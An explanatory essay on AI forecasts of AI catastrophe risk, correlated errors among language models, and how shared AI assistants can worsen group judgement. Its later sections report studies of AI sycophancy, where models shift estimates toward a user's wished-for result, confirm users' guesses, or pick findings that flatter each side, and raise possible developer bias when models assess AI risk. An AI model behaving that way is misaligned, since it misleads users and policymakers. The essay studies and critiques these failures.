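Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, and thinks a certain incident is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If the incident happens, the forecaster should raise the estimate to about 11%, by Bayes' theorem. Events can test how well the forecaster predicts incidents of this kind, but not whether "twice as likely" was correct, which the new estimate depends on. Short-run indicators are therefore better for tracking how much a forecaster's estimate should change than for checking whether the original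 estimate was right.

Consistency checks can be done without knowing the outcome. AIRO's figures pass the simplest ones, since the risk rises with later deadlines and the risk from AI is never higher than the risk from all causes. Another check uses the risk estimates for scores above and below the median on the capabilities index. Each half has a 50% chance by definition, so the two estimates must average to the overall estimate. If a model's overall estimate is 0.47% and its estimate for the upper half is 0.6%, its estimate for the lower half must be 0.34%.

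We can also turn the cumulative estimates into yearly rates. AIRO's medians imply a risk of AI catastrophe of 0.01% in the first year, then about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. These rates don't contradict each other, but they leave the roughly fourteenfold rise after the first year unexplained. The rise could reflect reasoning about the risk, or just the models' tendency to give very small numbers for short periods. The medians for different dates may come from different models, so it would be better to ask each model separately about its own forecasts.

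These checks test coherence, not accuracy, so a model could learn to pass every one and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Forecasts about simulated worlds can be checked against outcomes. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times and count how often something happens. If they ran it 10,000 times, an outcome with a true chance of 1% would usually happen between 80 and 120 times, so they could easily tell whether 1% or 5% was the better forecast. They could also test causal forecasts directly by changing one thing in the saved game, such as which side has an alliance, and comparing what follows.

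The institute hopes to use *Freeciv* to learn how much AI accuracy falls between ordinary questions and conditional or causal ones. It does not assume that AI predicts the world as well as it predicts the game, but the fall in accuracy may be similar in both. The same method could show whether models overestimate the likelihood of rare events. It would not show how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the game's designers chose its rules, while nobody knows the corresponding facts about advanced AI.

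### Should these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in public policy, even if the forecasters are sincere and skilled. They argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept. For example, if a government banned publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download, the companies and researchers who would lose out could ask why the risk is 6% and not 0.06%. The forecasters' good record would not answer that question, because it concerns other kinds of events. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to the estimates as academic work, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers.

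AIRO partly meets the demand for an explanation by including each model's rationale and sources. Readers can see which considerations each rationale includes, but they still need a reason to believe that these add up to 6%.

One reply is that refusing to give numbers makes matters worse. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that probabilities are clearer than words such as "likely", show how opinions change as evidence arrives, and let people hold forecasters to account. The argument about accountability is more persuasive for forecasts of AI progress, where events have already exposed many errors, than for forecasts of extinction. De Neufville adds that every decision involves an implicit forecast. For example, a government that ignores the risk is acting as though it were small.

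Some decisions need less precision than this argument suggests. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and a government thinks the rule is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by at least half a percentage point. The rule is then justified if the risk is at least 1%. All four of AIRO's models and the median LEAP expert put the risk above 1%, so the government would not have to choose between 2% and 6%. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.73%, which is too low to justify the rule. The government would then have to explain why it believed one group over the other, which Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't do.

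A single probability also leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs, such as why an event is likely and what would prevent it. De Neufville thinks AI can help, because it can answer follow-up questions that would be too slow and expensive to put to a panel of people. Harford worries that people who only read the AI's answer will miss the benefits of forecasting themselves. People learn from making a forecast, and taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make them less politically polarised.

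### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes replacing the single number. The main idea of Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a die. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers:

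- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One side in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far is a star still possible? Only two sides are known blanks, so the answer is 4/6, or 67%. This is Plausibility.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% reflects what the person doesn't know about the die. If they turned it over and saw the other sides, all three answers would be the same.

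For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the probability, here 1/3. A probability of 25% could come from an expert who claims no ignorance, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Similarly, AIRO's 6% could be [0.06, 0.94, 0] or [0.0006, 0.0094, 0.99]. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 6% in the first case and 99% in the second.

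An analyst can also discount an expert's answer. If an expert answers [0.2, 0.8, 0] but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable, the answer becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the third number represents ignorance. AIRO could easily ask its models for three numbers instead of one, and the answers might show that Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra disagree mainly about how much anyone knows.

Experts' judgements are harder to combine when they contradict each other. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, and another who is 75% reliable accuses Professor Plum. There is a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) that both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one killer. There is a 20% chance that only the first is reliable, a 15% chance that only the second is, and a 5% chance that neither is. Under one standard rule, the analyst throws out the impossible 60%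 and rescales the rest, which gives 50% for Mustard, 37.5% for Plum and 12.5% for "don't know". Experts on AI risk often contradict each other, so the result would depend heavily on how the analyst treated such conflicts.

The new numbers are no easier to check than the old one. Nobody can observe whether an expert's ignorance should have been 0.7 or 0.99, and a Brier score can only be calculated from a single probability. A decision-maker who hears that the Belief is 0.06% and the Plausibility is 99% must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and so must choose a probability in between, at least implicitly. People who prefer ordinary probabilities can also express ignorance by giving a range, or by saying how much new evidence would change their estimate.

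Lohn's simplest recommendation avoids most of these difficulties. Policymakers would still ask for the probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% might both answer "weak" to each question. They would then know that they differ mostly in what they assume when evidence is lacking.

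## How could shared AI assistants make a group's judgement worse?

Most trials of AI assistants score people individually, but a group's combined judgement also depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If many experts consult the same few models, each may become more accurate while their average gets worse. An assistant can also echo what experts already believe, make them more confident than the evidence justifies, or reflect the interests of the company that built it.

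### Why shared mistakes matter

Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels out another's underestimate. Suppose n judges are equally noisy, and the variance of each judge's error (its average squared size, if the judge has no bias) is σ². If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 20 judges are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their average is 5% of one judge's. If their correlation is 0.5, it is 52.5%, about what two independent judges would achieve. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that correlation the variance can't fall below 50%. The idea long predates language models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kish from 1965 and by Clemen and Winkler from 1986.

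A shared AI assistant can make people's errors more correlated even if everyone uses it sensibly. Suppose the errors of 20 people have a correlation of 0.2, and they all consult an AI that is as noisy as one of them but whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| How the group uses the AI | Variance of each person's error | Variance of the group average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses it | 100% | 24% |
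| Everyone moves halfway to its answer | 50% | 31% |
| People keep their own estimates, and the AI's answer gets a fifth of the weight in the average | 100% | 19% |

Moving halfway to the AI's answer helps each person by halving the variance of their error. But all 20 people then share the AI's error, which raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6 and makes the group's average less accurate. The group would do better if people kept their own answers and the AI's answer was counted once in the average.

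This harm disappears if the AI is accurate enough. In the example, moving halfway towards the AI's answer improves the group's average as long as the variance of the AI's error is less than 72% of the variance of one person's error. So a shared assistant would probably help most groups on questions that resolve within months, where the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. For contested risks, nobody knows whether the AI is accurate enough.

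### How often models are wrong together

Consulting models from several companies may not avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

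Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

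Flawed test questions may explain some of the agreement between models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly, and found that models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. This is unlikely to explain most of the agreement, but it means a shared "error" is occasionally a correct answer.

A vote among AI models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

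Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and at that correlation nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected to happen less than once. Weighting the models by accuracy and using other established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers.

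AI models can also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so combining the three is about as useful as combining 1.2 models with independent errors. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

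That correlation overstates how much the models' judgement was at fault. Two forecasters who both gave exactly the right probability for every event would still have perfectly matching errors, because the same outcomes would surprise them both. The models' shared bias is easier to interpret. On average, they overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed this. These older models had to give a number without explaining it, so newer systems that do research may have less of this bias.

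Several copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies that traded with each other had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Shared mistakes also make agreement among assistants weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose five assistants are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all five give the same answer. If their mistakes are independent, the answer has a 98.6% chance of being right. If they always agree because they are copies of one model, the chance is still 70%. The user sees five matching answers in both cases. In Kohli's test, unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time.

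A group can look for signs of shared errors by checking how often its AI advisers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would split, with at least two on each side. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time would split on about 61% of questions, although the majority would almost always be right. If advisers split much less often than this, they may share errors, or the questions may just be easy. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and a tool that hides it to avoid confusing people would remove a useful signal.

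The obvious remedy is to combine models that make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 113 forecasting questions, trying 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out of the combination lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less like the others'. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. These effects are small, and Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, chose the best combination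 using the same questions they scored it on. They also combined the models' forecasts directly. Giving each member of a group a different model might have less effect, because people don't simply copy their assistants.

### Do people with a shared assistant think more alike?

The clearest evidence that AI narrows people's ideas comes from creative work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes experiments in which people using ChatGPT came up with ideas that raters found more creative but that overlapped more. In the most extreme case, designing a toy, only 6% of the ideas people had with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% without it.

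Experts who rely on AI summaries might all overlook the same passage, even if they use different models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agree with each other several times more than with human readers about which sentences in a text are important.

AI does not always make people's ideas more alike. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI made student essays more alike in some respects, but changing the prompt could reverse this. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people made more unique guesses in groups that included AI.

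AI can also broaden a list of risks. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used AI to simulate participants brainstorming the consequences of four AI products, including a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. Thirty runs for each product produced between 27 and 47 distinct risks. Human participants, some of whom had AI help, named between 13 and 33 per product, and fewer of these concerned effects on society as a whole. But the experts' risks were judged more likely, and seven senior specialists who reviewed the AI's list added 19 risks to it. Groups that relied only on the AI's list would all have missed those 19.

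Forecasting tests this more directly, because researchers can compare individual and collective accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison in their trial with a good assistant, a biased one and a weak chatbot that refused to forecast. They used each group's median as its collective forecast. The table shows average errors, so lower numbers are better.

| Assistant | Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | Collective forecast, all six questions | Collective forecast, without the Bitcoin question |
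| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak chatbot (control) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, which many people seem to have misunderstood, the biased assistant improved individuals' forecasts but nearly doubled the error of the group's collective forecast. We would expect this if the assistant stopped people from making wild guesses but gave them all the same bias. Its own forecasts were too high on all six questions. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the biased assistant's group had the best collective forecast, and Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that shared assistants did not consistently harm collective accuracy. The good assistant did no detectable harm with or without that question, so the quality of a shared assistant may matter more to a group than to its individual members.

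Spiro looked for a similar effect among real forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those of the AI models, but no more than they would if people were learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts made before the launch with the first ones made after January 2023, when few people can have relied heavily on AI.

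A group can protect its independent judgements by recording everyone's estimate before they consult the AI, much as the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol collect private first estimates. It can then compare the average of the first estimates with the average of the final ones to see how far the assistant moved the group. The closest test is *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), in which people wrote metaphors with AI help. Diversity fell mainly when the AI supplied the ideas, and groups kept the benefit of their members' diversity when people came up with the ideas themselves.

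That was a creative task, so it does not show that recording estimates first would make forecasts more accurate. People may also put less effort into a first answer if they know help is coming, as the clinicians with difficult kidney cases seem to have done. A group could reduce this problem by scoring the first estimates as well as the final ones on questions that resolve soon.

### Assistants that tell people what they want to hear

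Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It probably comes partly from training in which people rate a model's answers, since people often give higher ratings to answers they agree with. A sycophantic assistant may praise a weak argument, or change a correct answer when the user objects. It can also change an analysis after the user merely mentions the result they hope for.

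In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested fourteen models for this last kind of sycophancy. They created five years of price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which took part in mergers. Because they had generated the data, they knew that the mergers raised prices by about 4.2% on average by the end. They gave each model the same records with three different requests: to determine the effect of mergers, to show that mergers raise prices, and to show that they do not.

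The models that gave the most accurate estimates in response to neutral requests were often the ones whose estimates shifted most when the user wanted a particular result. When the user wanted to show that hospital mergers had no effect on prices, the estimates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. The same happened when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

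They suggest that a more capable model has more opportunities to choose a method that gives the answer the user wants, because it knows more defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at working out what that answer is. The link between capability and the shifts is less certain than the shifts themselves, because it rests on fourteen models and essentially one task, and companies have since released newer models. But it is a reason not to choose an assistant only for its benchmark scores.

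One objection is that "show that prices did not rise" is an instruction to argue a case, so the models did what they were told. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings charitably without changing its estimate of the effect. This seems right for analysis, since even a lawyer who asks for the best arguments for one side needs an honest estimate of the chance of winning.

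The same weakness could affect studies of AI risk. An AI company might ask an assistant to show that the results of a safety test are reassuring, while a campaign group asks it to show that the same results are alarming. Each could then publish a competent-looking analysis that supports its position.

### Two camps with one assistant

An assistant can widen a disagreement between two groups without saying anything false. Suppose there are six relevant findings about AI risk. Three should each double a reader's estimate of the odds of a catastrophe and three should each halve it, so someone who hears all six should not change their mind. A sycophantic assistant tells each user about all three findings that support their view and only one that opposes it.

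| User | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.25% |
| Worried expert | 25% | 57% |

Both users applied Bayes' theorem correctly to what they heard, but wrongly assumed that the assistant had chosen the findings without regard to their opinions. Each is now more confident, and can say that an AI system reviewed the evidence and agreed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show how a long conversation of this kind can lead even a perfectly rational user to become confident in a false belief.

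Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the idea with a number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They told 557 people that the sequence 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people's first guesses in such games are too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each round, participants stated a guess and how sure they were, and a chatbot gave them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule.

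| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own way, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own way, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was no better than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it increased their confidence by a similar amount. Examples chosen without regard to the person's guess helped about twice as many people as examples chosen to contradict it (first two rows). An assistant that ignores the user's opinion may therefore be better than one that challenges it. But the task took only about five minutes, and more people dropped out of the group given random examples than out of the others, so a test with real evidence is still needed.

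A much broader experiment suggests that sycophancy does not usually push people's choices further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before making a final choice. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, but it still moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

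The result surprised the experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version told to be more sycophantic no longer brought people together, but it did not detectably push them apart.

People also became more confident, whether or not the task had a correct answer. So two camps could each become more confident, as in the example with six findings, while their views moved closer together. Whether that improves the group's judgement depends on whether the assistant pulled them towards the truth or towards its own errors.

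Experts on AI risk may benefit less from the information than these participants did, because many already know the other side's arguments. Flattery might then have relatively more influence on them, though nobody has shown this.

The usual proposal is to ask blinded questions, which do not reveal the user's opinion or the answer they hope for. Allen and Peterson's neutral request was blinded, and the leading models were more accurate with it. Allen and Peterson also suggest asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming ways. If the estimate changes with the wording, the user knows that something other than the evidence is affecting it.

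Hiding a user's opinion from the assistant is harder in a long conversation about AI risk, because their wording or earlier questions may reveal it. A group could have someone else write the questions, then give everyone the same answers. This would stop the assistant from flattering each person separately but would expose them all to the same errors. The group would therefore still need to collect everyone's independent estimates before showing them the answers.

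### Numbers that look more certain than they are

Assistants can give more precise answers than the evidence supports. Schoenegger and colleagues instructed the good assistant in their trial to give probabilities to two decimal places. No evidence could distinguish a 6.37% risk of an AI catastrophe from a 6.41% risk, but the extra digits may lead people to think that somebody has measured the risk.

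Correlated errors can make a group's estimate look too precise, even when everyone rounds their numbers. Suppose 20 experts use the same assistant to estimate a risk, and the standard deviation of their answers is 4 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of their average would be about 0.9 points (4/√20). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 4.1 points. This is because the spread of their answers reflects only the half of the error variance that they don't share, so each expert's error has a variance of 32, not 16. The variance of their average is 52.5% of 32, or 16.8, and the square root of that is about 4.1. With a margin of two standard errors, the group might report a risk of "6%, give or take 2" when it should report "6%, give or take 8", a range that includes zero.

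AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions with or without AI advice and could decline to answer any of them. Those with advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. If twenty people who don't know the answer use the same assistant, they could therefore all give similar estimates, which a reader might mistake for a consensus.

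Allowing people to say "I don't know" is therefore not enough. Before members see the assistant's answer, a group could ask them whether they have any evidence for a number, and report how many said no. Lohn's proposal to record ignorance as a separate number would also help, as long as people fill it in themselves. Links to sources, such as those in Elicit's software, let users check an assistant's facts but not a probability of extinction, because no source contains the correct figure.

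### When AI companies' models assess the risks of AI

The AIRO dashboard launched with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Both companies sell AI, so they have an interest in how dangerous people think it is. A low estimate might help them avoid regulation, but a high one could make their products seem powerful or support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Developers decide what their models learn from and which answers to reward, so a model's answers could come to favour its maker's position without anyone intending it.

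The evidence on whether this happens is thin. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks others' answers, it tends to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. Shared mistakes could explain this without favouritism. Two models that make the same mistake will mark each other's wrong answer as correct, and models from the same developer share slightly more mistakes. The result also concerns multiple-choice questions rather than estimates of danger.

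AIRO's own forecasts differed even between models from the same company. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but the median of the four models implies that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave an estimate at least three times as high.

A direct test would give models the same description of an AI system and its safety record, but change the name of the company that built it. If a model rated the system as less dangerous when its own maker was named, that would be good evidence of bias. Removing the names might also reduce the bias. Allen and Peterson removed them when they used GPT-5.2 to extract the results from all fourteen models' reports, including its own. A person who checked 46 of the reports almost always agreed with GPT-5.2 about the size of the effect. But extracting a number from a report leaves much less room for bias than judging how dangerous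 a company's product is.

Swapping or removing names would not reveal a bias that all models share, such as a tendency to make AI in general seem safer than it is. Using models from more companies might not help either. AIRO's estimate for 2050 is well above the LEAP experts' estimate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models understated the risk. But since nobody knows the true risk, the comparison cannot show whether the models are biased, or in which direction.
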